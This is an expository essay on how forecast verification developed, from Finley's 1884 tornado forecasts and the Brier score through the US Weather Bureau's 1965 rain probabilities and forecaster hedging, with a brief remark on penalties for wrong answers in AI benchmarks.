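# How forecasting institutions came to reward calibrated probabilities, and what AI evaluation can learn from them

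## Why counting correct forecasts misleads, and how probabilities are scored

Forecast verification means scoring forecasts against what happened. Meteorologists developed most of its methods, but they are relevant to anyone who grades statements about things still unknown, including managers of intelligence analysts and developers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A *categorical forecast* says that an event will or will not happen. A *probability forecast* gives the event a number, such as a 30% chance of rain. The obvious way to grade categorical forecasts is by the share that came true, but problems with this method emerged in 1884 with tornado forecasts.

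### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he studied the surface weather map and declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. When he came to check the results he read "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. The percentages of correct forecasts that he published that July mostly ran above 95%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pooled all 2,803 forecasts:

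| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

That makes 2,708 correct forecasts, or 96.6%. (Finley printed his percentages by district and month, so the pooled figure is a later one.)

Within a month, someone signing only as "G" replied in a letter to *Science* that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could predict no tornadoes all season and average 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, guesses that G was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, though nothing in the literature confirms it. Gilbert did make the same argument under his own name in September. In the passage, which Halbert (2021) reproduces in *Library Series*, Gilbert says Finley's fallacy was to class forecasts of a rare event with forecasts of its absence, as if the two were equally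 hard. Anyone could match or beat Finley, without looking at a weather map, by always forecasting "no tornado" everywhere. On the pooled figures, that policy is right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%, but misses all 51 tornadoes.

Gilbert proposed a score that left out the 2,680 cases in which Finley had correctly forecast no tornado. The remaining 123 occasions had a tornado forecast, a tornado, or both, and Finley was right on 28 of them. But 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random over the same districts and dates would have hit about 1.8 tornadoes by luck (100 × 51 / 2,803). Gilbert therefore subtracted 1.8 from both 28 and 123, which gave Finley a score of 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216. In November, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different score. He imagined that the forecasts came from a mixture of two witnesses, one infallible and one ignorant, and asked what share of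 the questions the infallible witness must have answered to produce Finley's results. That share equals the fraction of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the fraction of tornado-free cases in which he forecast one: 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523.

A forecaster who never warns gets zero on both measures, so both fix the fault Gilbert found. Finley's scores on the two still differ by more than a factor of two. Most of the gap comes from his 72 false alarms, which make up over half of Gilbert's 123 occasions but less than 3% of Peirce's 2,752 quiet cases. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre, notes that for rare events Peirce's measure approaches the share of events that were correctly forecast. Which measure treats Finley fairly depends on how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed tornado, and people in the district will not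 all agree on that.

Some contemporaries went further. Murphy quotes the mathematician Myrick Doolittle, who thought in 1888 that subtracting chance from such mixed percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number could measure the value of a set of forecasts. A writer named Nichols pointed out in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction, and that users would benefit from knowing how certain the forecaster was.

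Finley's table supports Nichols. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "favourable" forecasts and 0.9% of his "unfavourable" ones, compared with 1.8% of all forecasts. He could therefore identify districts where a tornado was about fifteen times as likely as average, a real achievement for 1884. His yes-or-no wording hid this skill, because a district with a 28% chance of a tornado usually won't have one.

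### The Brier score

If a forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and it rains, the forecast was not wrong. Doswell and Brooks, in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer for working forecasters, point out that only a collection of such forecasts can be meaningfully evaluated. The usual method of scoring them goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to let the scoring system "do the forecasting". Forecasters who know the system may do this because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather.

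The *Brier score*, in its modern form, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecast of 100% scores 0 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry.

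Brier's own example used ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. They scored 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain". On the modern scale, that is 0.095. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another and gave 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. When Brier wrote, Weather Bureau staff had been trying the score on experimental six-hour forecasts for several months, fifteen years before the Bureau's rain probabilities of 1965. He attributed some of their early objections to disillusionment, since the exercise had shown them how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

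To see why Brier's score leaves no room for gaming, let *q* be the probability that the forecaster believes and *p* the probability that the forecaster states. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected cost is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster has no influence over *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability actually believed. *Hedging* means reporting some other probability because of how people will judge or receive the forecast. Under a proper rule it cannot improve the expected score. (In everyday speech "hedging" often means giving a probability at all. In this literature, a forecaster who believes 60% and says 60% is not hedging, and one who rounds it up to a confident "yes"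 is.)

A small change to a proper score can make it improper. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, compares the Brier score with a linear score, which uses the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it. Under the linear score, a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60%, but only 0.40 for saying 100%. Unless the forecaster believes the chance is exactly 50%, the best policy is to say 0% or 100%, so the linear score rewards categorical forecasts over honest probabilities.

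The chief rival to Brier's score is the *logarithmic score*, also proper, under which a forecaster pays minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The two agree that honesty is the best policy and differ over the price of a confident mistake:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
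| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gave 1% to an event that then occurred from one who gave 0.1%. The logarithmic score adds about 2.3 to the penalty for each further factor of ten, without limit, so a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens brings an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can average away. If Finley's "unfavourable" had meant a 0% chance, he would have received that penalty for the first tornado he missed. This severity suits a setting where false certainty is the main danger, but it also lets a few bad forecasts dominate an average. Both scores are proper, so an institution choosing between them has to decide which of these problems it minds more.

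### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score because of poor calibration or poor resolution. *Calibration*, which meteorologists call reliability, is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. *Resolution* is how well the forecaster separates cases where the event happens from cases where it does not.

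Calibration is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be perfectly calibrated in the long run, but the forecast won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Doswell and Brooks call this a "know-nothing" forecast. It repeats the long-run frequency (the *climatology*) and is the usual *baseline forecast*, the one that anyone could make without skill.

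Murphy, the historian of the Finley affair, had shown in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that the two qualities come apart. Sort the *N* forecasts into groups by stated probability. In group *k* there are *n*ₖ forecasts, all stating *P*ₖ, and the event happens with frequency *f*ₖ; over all the forecasts together it happens with frequency *f*. Then

Brier score = Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*P*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

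The first sum measures miscalibration, the gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. The second sum, resolution, is subtracted, so it lowers the score. It grows as the groups' outcomes differ more from one another. The last term, *f*(1 − *f*), is usually called uncertainty. It depends only on how common the event is and is largest when the event happens half the time.

Murphy's original proof was long, but Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the decomposition with almost no algebra by comparing the scores of the original forecasts, a corrected set and a constant climatological forecast. The corrected set replaces each stated probability with the frequency that actually followed it, so if it rained after 40% of the "60%" forecasts, every "60%" becomes "40%". Miscalibration is how much the correction improves the original score,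 resolution is how much the corrected set beats the constant forecast, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's own score. For the forecaster who says 30% every day, the stated probability, observed frequency and long-run frequency are all 30%. Miscalibration and resolution are therefore both zero, leaving only uncertainty, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the same score that Brier's know-nothing forecaster received.

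Uncertainty differs from place to place and event to event, which makes raw Brier scores treacherous to compare. Forecasting tornadoes at a constant 1.8% yields a score of 0.018, far better than the best rain forecaster could hope for, and takes no skill whatever. Meteorologists therefore prefer a *skill score*, the percentage by which a forecaster's error is smaller than the baseline's:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

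Perfect forecasts get 100%, the baseline gets 0%, and anything worse than the baseline is negative. Brier's ten forecasts had a skill of 55%.

Scoring Finley's forecasts this way gives a result that neither he nor Gilbert could have shown. The table gives the total squared error over all 2,803 cases and the skill against a constant forecast of 1.8%.

| Forecast | Total squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
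| Finley's words read as 100% and 0% | 95.0 | −90% |
| Always 0% (never a tornado) | 51.0 | −2% |
| Always 1.8% | 50.1 | 0% |
| 28% where Finley said "favourable", 0.9% elsewhere | 43.0 | +14% |

Murphy's decomposition breaks the 95.0 into 52.0 of miscalibration, minus 7.1 of resolution, plus 50.1 of uncertainty. Nearly all of Finley's avoidable error came from treating a 28% chance as a certainty. If he had kept the same maps and judgements and changed only the probabilities, he would have beaten the baseline by 14%. Those probabilities come from hindsight, so the 14% somewhat overstates what he could have achieved, but a forecaster who kept records could have learned them within a season or two. Doolittle had reached the same figure, 0.142, in his first paper on the subject, published in 1885, by multiplying two fractions and allowing for chance.

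The correction worked for Finley because his forecasts already had some resolution. Zhu and Ebert write in their teaching material on verification that a statistician can in principle always correct a forecaster's reliability afterward, but that this adjustment cannot add resolution, which has to come from knowing something about the weather.

Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, describes two experienced forecasters who gave probabilities of aircraft icing near several large US cities, some as outlooks 12 to 18 hours ahead and some for the next 1 to 8 hours. The outlooks were well calibrated. The short-term probabilities were too high: when the forecasters said 50%, icing occurred only about a quarter of the time. Yet the short-term forecasts had more skill, 24% against 17%, because the forecasters could better distinguish icy from ice-free conditions at shorter lead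 times. An institution that ranked the two sets by calibration alone would have put the less skilful outlooks first.

Forecasters can also manipulate calibration when it is scored on its own. Doswell and Brooks describe a forecaster whose "10%" days have been too dry, and who says 10% on a day that looks 90% likely to be wet to bring the average up. This may improve the calibration record, but it worsens the Brier score, which counts the full error of that forecast. This is a good reason to grade people on a proper score and keep the decomposition for diagnosis. The choice of proper score matters little for diagnosis, since Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that they all split into calibration and resolution in the same way.

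Most weaknesses of skill scores come from the baseline. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score of the usual kind, averaged over individual forecasts, can give every unskilled forecaster the same mark, so someone has to choose which unskilled forecaster to use as the baseline. They also note that if the baseline is the event's frequency in the sample under test, as is common, the skill score is no longer exactly proper, though the effect shrinks as the sample grows. A baseline that is too easy to beat is a bigger problem in practice. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperature with a measure for whole distributions that works much like Brier's. The forecasts' error was over a third smaller than that of the long-run climate, but less than a quarter smaller than that of a forecast based on the previous summer's temperature.

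### What a wrong answer costs

Not every forecaster or test-taker can state a probability. Often the only choices are to commit to an answer or to decline, and an *abstention* is a reply such as "I don't know" in place of an answer. Scoring can still take account of confidence here, by way of an *error penalty*. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. Someone whose chance of being right is *p* expects from answering

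*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

This *t* is the *confidence threshold*. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a 3-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. Solving the formula for the penalty gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so "wrong answers lose 3 points" and "answer only if you are more than 75% sure" are the same instruction to anyone who wants the highest expected score. Most AI benchmarks still have no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and any guess is at least as good as abstaining.

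The same reasoning explains Gilbert's result. Under a count of correct forecasts, saying "tornado" instead of "no tornado" gains a point if a tornado occurs and loses a point if none does. The implied penalty is therefore 1 and the threshold is 50%, so a tornado forecast raises the count on average only where a tornado is more likely than not. The chance was seldom that high in the districts Finley called "favourable".

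| Finley's forecasts | "Favourable" forecasts followed by a tornado | Finley correct | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 6 of 43 (14%) | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8-hour | 11 of 25 (44%) | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 8 of 10 (80%) | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16-hour | 3 of 22 (14%) | 95.2% | 98.1% |

Measured by the share of correct forecasts, he beat a forecaster who never predicted a tornado only in the eight-hour forecasts for May, the one batch in which more than half of his tornado forecasts came true. In March, he would have scored higher by never predicting a tornado.

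Few people in the path of a tornado would wait for a 50% chance of being hit before taking shelter. Brown sets out the standard model of such decisions, in which someone can pay for protection or risk a larger loss, and should pay when the probability of the loss exceeds the ratio of the cost to the loss. A grower who can spend $20 to prevent $100 of frost damage should do so whenever the chance of frost exceeds 20%. A neighbour who would have to spend $60 to prevent the same damage should wait until the chance exceeds 60%. A categorical forecast of "frost" or "no frost" holds both growers to a single threshold chosen by the forecaster, while a probability lets each apply their own.

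A single threshold measures a forecaster's confidence only coarsely, however. With a penalty of 3 points, someone who answers is scored the same way whether they were 76% or 99% sure. Measuring confidence more finely requires many thresholds, and every proper scoring rule is in effect a weighted mixture of them. Equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score, and extra weight near 0 and 1 gives the logarithmic score.

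## The US Weather Bureau's rain probabilities of 1965

In 1950, Brier published a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but for another fifteen years most Americans got their rain forecasts in words. Weather Bureau forecasters wrote "rain", "no rain", or something in between, such as "chance" or "likely". When the Bureau adopted percentages nationwide in 1965, it could draw on almost half a century of small trials.

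### Trials before 1965

Some weather forecasters quoted odds and probabilities more than 200 years ago, and others discussed the reasons for doing so before 1900, according to Murphy (1998) in *The early history of probability forecasts*. Historians had long credited W. E. Cooke with being the first to deal explicitly with uncertainty in weather forecasts. In 1906 he was grading his forecasts in Western Australia by how confident he was in them. Cooke had become the colony's first Government Astronomer in 1896 and held the post for 16 years, according to Hutchison (1980) in *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer*.

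In 1920 C. Hallenbeck described rain forecasts for the Pecos Valley that the Weather Bureau's office at Roswell, New Mexico, issued as percentages. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, thinks this may be the first account of recognisably modern probability forecasts, because they tied a number to a clearly defined event. Brier argued for probability forecasts inside the Bureau in 1944, six years before the paper that made the Brier score known. According to Lyons, he proposed that more use of probability statements would make forecasts more valuable and simpler to verify.

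Forecasters at Salt Lake City tried attaching confidence factors to their rain and temperature forecasts in the winter of 1949–50, with good results. The public first got regular rain probabilities in 1955 from the Travelers Weather Service, a private firm in Hartford, Connecticut. The Bureau's own offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco followed in 1956 and 1957 (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). Halbert Root examined four winters of San Francisco forecasts and concluded that experienced forecasters could give economically useful probabilities up to two days ahead. Frederick Sanders, who ran forecasting exercises at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found some skill up to three days ahead.

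### Philadelphia, 1963 to 1965

The most complete figures from before the changeover come from the Bureau's airport station in Philadelphia. Stallard described the work on behalf of the station's staff in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, beginning with two complaints about ordinary practice. The first was that forecasters who wanted to avoid criticism too often said flatly that it would or would not rain when they could not know. The second was that those who did qualify a forecast used words with no agreed meaning. "Chance" meant 50% to some forecasters and less than 20% to others.

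From 1 February 1963 to 31 January 1965 the forecaster on duty gave a probability of rain four times a day, usually for each 12-hour stretch that the forecast covered. These were judgements, with no formula behind them. The staff discouraged 0% and 100% except for the first stretch. A forecast verified if the gauge at Philadelphia International Airport caught a measurable amount. For a baseline, Stallard took the previous twenty years of records, in which rain fell in 22.5% of 12-hour periods. The counts for forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead were:

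| Stated probability | Forecasts | Followed by rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| Under 10% (average 2%) | 781 | 22 | 3% |
| All | 1,462 | 262 | 18% |

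(The halves arise because Stallard shared out the few forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the neighbouring rows.)

For stated probabilities of 80% or lower, the observed frequency is within three percentage points of the forecast. Only the top two rows look overconfident, since it rained after 50 of their 59 forecasts, or 85%. The forecasts also had plenty of resolution. More than half of all periods were given a chance of rain under 10%, and it rained in only 22 of those 781 periods.

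Overall, the forecasts had an average squared error 41% lower than that of a forecaster who said 22.5% every time. This baseline was slightly too easy to beat because the two years were drier than the previous twenty, with rain in only 18% of periods. Measured against a constant forecast of 18%, the improvement would have been about one percentage point smaller.

Stallard then used a method from Sanders to divide the forecasts' shortfall from perfection into the part due to miscalibration and the part due to poor resolution. Each row below adds up to 100.

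| Hours after the weather map | Error below climatology (%) | Lost to miscalibration | Lost to poor resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 | 53 | 1 | 46 |
| 6–18 | 49 | 0 | 51 |
| 12–24 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| 18–30 | 36 | 0 | 64 |
| 24–36 | 33 | 1 | 66 |
| 36–48 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Forecasters knew less about the weather further ahead and adjusted their probabilities accordingly, so their forecasts stayed calibrated out to 36 hours even as resolution declined. Beyond 36 hours, calibration worsened too. At 36 to 48 hours, rain followed only 5 of 16 forecasts of 50%, a slightly lower rate than the 10 in 30 for forecasts of 40%. Stallard judged that at this range the average forecaster could not distinguish between probabilities ten points apart from 40% upward. He recommended 20-point steps for these forecasts and finer steps for the first day.

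He also wanted to verify forecasts against five or ten gauges instead of one. In a five-month trial with ten stations between Baltimore and Newark, the gain over climatology rose from 40% to 55%. Some of that rise may have come from another change he made in the trial, which was to count rain only if it reached 0.05 inch or lasted more than an hour.

Stallard concluded that an experienced forecaster could give probabilities as successfully as categorical forecasts. He published no scores for categorical forecasts, so this comparison rests on his own judgement. The calibration figures can be assessed without that comparison, although they come from a single office.

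### Cressman's memo and the private test

On 10 June 1965, a little over four months after the Philadelphia experiment ended, the Bureau's director, George Cressman, sent a memo to all his regional directors. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) reprinted the memo with the results from the Western Region.

Cressman wrote that the Bureau's hardest daily problem was to reduce forecast errors to a level that fairly represented the science and that the public would accept, and that nobody knew what either level was. In the meantime, the Bureau could at least tell people how uncertain a forecast was. Verification statistics would do this, but laymen found them hard to use, so he was inclined to think that the most practical way was "through the language of probability". Recent experiments had persuaded him that forecasters could produce useful probabilities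 and that the public could understand them.

He expected some forecasters to need brief training, and he wanted press releases to prepare the public before any probabilities appeared. He also planned for local forecasts to stop stating how much of an area would get wet, since the probability of rain at a point made that unnecessary. He attached a phased plan and asked the regions for criticisms.

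The changeover began with a trial in the Western Region from October 1965 to March 1966, during which the probabilities were not released to the public. The region's programme for the trial listed three purposes: to accustom forecasters to probabilities, to find out how good each office's probabilities were, and to measure what local offices added to the guidance they received from larger centres. Six forecast centres sent out guidance probabilities, and 26 local stations, from San Diego to Glasgow, Montana, made their own after seeing them. Most stations issued forecasts four times a day, for five periods that together reached 72 hours ahead.

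The region's instructions defined the event as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation in the official rain gauge during the forecast period. Forecasters could use thirteen values: 0, 2, 5 and 10%, then steps of ten up to 100%. After each period, the local office wrote the squared error next to the forecast.

Stations mailed their sheets to the regional office in Salt Lake City every week. The office calculated each station's Sanders score, its name for the skill score against climatology, and returned results monthly. It computed climatology separately for each station where it had the data, so a forecaster in Las Vegas had to beat the frequency of rain there and got no advantage from the dry climate.

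A second group of sixteen stations practised from January to March 1966, most without guidance of their own, and drew their own calibration curves. At the end of each month, the staff counted how often they had used each probability and how often rain followed. In an example from the instructions, a station had said 80% forty times and rain followed 24 times, so the observed frequency was 60% and the station was over-forecasting. Forecasters plotted the results against a printed diagonal, with a separate line for each of the three forecast periods. They sent the graphs to the scientific staff in Salt Lake City, who returned them with comments.

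Stations were instructed to get their calibration right first and then improve resolution by using as many high and low probabilities as they could without harming calibration. A station could have had a good calibration curve without any resolution, since forecasting its long-run frequency of rain every day would have put its only point on the diagonal. The Stockton and Salem stations also computed their own skill against climatology, which the instructions did not require.

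The test seems to have become a training course well before it ended. On 1 September the regional director told stations that the results would help decide whether to continue with probabilities and release them to the public. By 30 December, halfway through the test, the region's chief of scientific services had told stations to expect most local forecasts to include probabilities after an orientation period. These western stations were still practising in private in March 1966, although later histories date the national programme to 1965.

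### What the western stations achieved

Diemer averaged each station's percentage improvement over climatology across the six months:

| Forecast range | Centres' guidance | Local offices |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 36 hours | 14% | 21% |
| 36 to 72 hours | 3% | 6% |

On these averages, local forecasters cut the guidance's remaining error by about 8% over the first 36 hours and 3% after that. Diemer noted that the figures are averages of percentages, which differ from percentages calculated from the total errors. A dry station with a tiny baseline error therefore counts as much as a wet one, and its percentage can vary widely from month to month. At Bishop, in the California desert, the guidance ranged from far better than climatology to far worse.

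Forecasts in Philadelphia had achieved gains of 33% to 53% within the first 36 hours. The climates, the months covered and the methods of averaging differ, so these figures don't show that Philadelphia had better forecasters.

Stations also differed a good deal. Medford and Boise improved on their guidance in every month, San Diego in only two of six months, and Winnemucca in none of the four months for which it had data. Most local offices could improve on the guidance for periods up to 24 hours ahead, and a few could beyond 36 hours. Diemer therefore advised against a uniform rule for when local forecasters should stop making their own judgements and copy the guidance.

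The most common fault was forecasting high probabilities too often. After three months the regional staff reported "considerable over-forecasting in the higher probability values", with more skill at low values such as 2% and 5%. They particularly warned stations in dry places. Where it rains in 4% of periods, a forecast of 20% is already five times the normal chance. They likened this to forecasting 100% where the normal chance is 20%, but that comparison is too strong, since a 20% forecast still leaves an 80% chance of no rain. Even so, a forecaster who always gave 20% at such a station would have an expected squared error of 0.064, against 0.038 for a constant 4%, which is a skill of −67%.

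Las Vegas had this problem. The guidance it received from Los Angeles beat climatology over the first 36 hours only in December, and then by 3%. The guidance did somewhat better at longer range, which Diemer took as a sign that it considerably over-forecast rain at short range. The local forecasters improved on the guidance every month, but it was so poor that they still beat climatology in only three of the six months.

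Of the sixteen stations that drew their own curves, nine achieved good calibration, five needed more training, and two sent in too little data to judge. Diemer reported that skill mostly rose as forecasters got used to probabilities, and that Ely, Pocatello and Astoria, in the first group, improved too. Seattle's guidance for Pendleton was worse than climatology from October to December, then better by 6% in January, 10% in February and 19% in March. Practice is a natural explanation, but the weather also changed between autumn and spring, and no group of untrained forecasters worked through the same months for comparison.

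### Calibration in the following decades

Even some advocates of probabilities did not fully trust the first public numbers. In 1966 the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed "quality control" for them. As Wilks explains, Epstein expressed his trust in a stated probability as a number of imaginary past forecasts. Before seeing any verification, he gave the Bureau's probabilities the weight of about ten such forecasts. At that weight, when a forecaster said 50%, the true chance could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 80%.

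Each real forecast then adds to the imaginary ten. If a forecaster has said *p* on *n* occasions and rain followed *r* times, the best estimate of what *p* means is

(10*p* + *r*)/(10 + *n*).

Before using any observations, Epstein's method estimates that the true chance of rain when Philadelphia forecasts 80% is 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. It rained in 28 of the 35 periods with that forecast, so the estimate becomes (8 + 28)/(10 + 35), which is still 80%, but the standard deviation falls to 6 points.

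A national service accumulates evidence much faster than one airport does. Wilks cites a 1985 paper by Murphy that includes about 12,000 US rain forecasts from half of 1980 alone. Wilks describes the calibration of the operational forecasts as excellent over many years, and argues that with samples like these, users can take the stated probabilities literally.

Murphy and Winkler also concluded, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. They drew on operational and experimental programmes in the United States. Their review *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) called the field unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail.

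In one of the experiments, fourteen forecasters at the St Louis office of the National Weather Service, the Bureau's successor, made 771 sets of forecasts for Winkler and Murphy between November 1972 and March 1973. Their average probability of rain at a typical point in the metropolitan area was 22.9%, and on average it rained at 22.7% of the twenty gauges. Their low probabilities were slightly too high and their high ones slightly too low, whereas the western stations' high probabilities in 1965 had been too high.

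The same forecasters did much worse when Winkler and Murphy asked for the chance of rain *somewhere* in the area. Their forecasts averaged 24.0%, but at least one gauge recorded rain in 33.2% of periods. On 59 occasions they gave the whole area a lower chance of rain than a single point inside it, even though rain at that point would also count as rain in the area.

By the 1980s forecasters also had good statistical guidance, which the Weather Service computed from weather models. Sangster and Manker (1986), in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*, tested a version of it on 62 days in the cool season of 1985–86, with the probabilities rounded to six values. It rained after 65 of 565 forecasts of 10% (11.5%) and 99 of 273 forecasts of 30% (36.3%). Sangster also made his own forecasts from a newer model, and when his forecast and the guidance were both 90%,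 it rained 89.8% of the time. The public did not receive these forecasts, but they show how good the guidance was that local forecasters could start from.

Canada's weather service announced rain probabilities for its public forecasts in 1982, seventeen years after the US programme began, and still included them in 2024 (Canadian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society Archives, *Probability of Precipitation (PoP) in Public Forecasts Announced*, 2024).

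### Which parts of the rollout mattered

Diemer credited the guidance. In one of the western programmes, forecasters wrote down one probability before they saw the centre's number and another after, and the second set scored better. The region tested no other feature of the rollout by comparing forecasts made with and without it. Diemer also credited practice, on the weaker evidence that scores rose over a single winter.

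Sangster had worked closely with the programme since its start. He and Manker stressed feedback because the same person must make many forecasts of 40% before a verification system can show how well that person is doing. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, pointed to the years of experiments before the national programme. They added that forecasters and the public resisted the probabilities at first but later came to regard them as an important part of the forecast.

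We can only infer that the other features helped, because no region released its probabilities from the first day or scored its stations without a baseline. Six months of private forecasting plausibly let forecasters make their early mistakes before the public saw their probabilities, and a baseline for each station plausibly made the scores seem fair in Las Vegas as well as Seattle.

The short list of permitted values is easier to defend. Philadelphia's forecasters gave a probability of 50% only 23 times in two years at 12 to 24 hours ahead, and finer steps would have left even fewer cases of each value from which to learn what it meant. Coarser steps also lose little accuracy. When Sangster and Manker compared guidance in twelve values with guidance in six, the longer list improved the Brier score by only 0.4% to 1.6%, depending on the forecast range.

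The St Louis results are the best indirect evidence for fixing one event and scoring forecasts of it every day. The same forecasters, predicting the same weather, were well calibrated on the quantity they had forecast for years but off by nine percentage points on a closely related one that they did not routinely forecast. Winkler and Murphy suspected that the forecasters had misunderstood this second quantity, the area probability, and years of scores on it would presumably have exposed the misunderstanding.

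Not all forecasters liked or followed the official definition of the rain probability, which was the average chance of rain at a point. In a survey of almost 700 Weather Service forecasters in the early 1970s, only 40.1% preferred that definition, while 35.6% would have preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the area. Some admitted to using other definitions when they made their forecasts. This made the probabilities harder to interpret for the public, who had misreadings of their own.

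Sangster and Manker also objected to the threshold. Under the 0.01-inch rule, a forecaster who says 10% gets the same penalty whether a hundredth of an inch or two inches of rain falls, though only the downpour feels like a blunder. They proposed replacing the single threshold, which the Weather Service had used for twenty years, with three (a trace, 0.04 inch and 0.40 inch). Wilks, writing decades later, reports that the threshold was still 0.01 inch.

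The reform was also narrower than Cressman had hoped. He had wanted the Bureau to use probabilities "wherever appropriate" in its forecasts, especially for weather with important effects on what people did. Eight years later, Murphy and Winkler found that rain was still the only part of the public forecast given as a probability, and that forecasters still stated everything else, including temperature, as if it were certain.

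## What weather forecasters were rewarded for after the change

The proof that honesty earns the best Brier score assumes that forecasters care only about their score. After 1965, government forecasters also cared about how the public interpreted their probabilities and whether they could beat the computer's forecasts. Commercial forecasters also needed to keep their audiences.

### Hedging among government forecasters

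Most of what we know about hedging inside the National Weather Service comes from forecasters' own accounts. Murphy and Winkler's *Probability Forecasts* (1974) summarises a questionnaire they sent to the service's offices in May 1972, which also exposed the disagreement over what a rain probability meant. They tried to reach every meteorologist with experience of making rain probabilities and a sample of the technicians who made them. Of 1,015 questionnaires, 689 came back, with response rates ranging from 58% in the Western Region to 89% in the Central Region. The questionnaire also asked how forecasters' official probabilities related to their actual judgements, and what caused any difference.

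About half of the forecasters said their impressions of how the public interpreted the numbers affected their forecasts. Some moved their forecasts toward a categorical "rain" or "no rain", and others toward the climatological frequency. Where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% might have issued 80% or 60%. Both are hedging in the technical sense. These self-reports can't establish how far the published numbers moved.

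The Brier score only weakly discouraged forecasters from misreporting their probabilities. The expected penalty is the square of the shift, so moving a probability by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score, where lower is better. The service's next-day forecasts scored roughly 0.10 in 2008–10, the period of a later study, so shading every probability by ten points would have made the score only about a tenth worse. A forecaster might accept that penalty to avoid angry calls from the public.

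Calibration tables might not reveal the habit. Suppose one forecaster issues 70% whenever their honest estimate is 60%, and a colleague issues 70% whenever theirs is 80%. If their honest estimates are accurate and they do this equally often, rain will follow 70% of their combined forecasts. The office will look perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts no longer distinguish days with a 60% chance of rain from days with an 80% chance.

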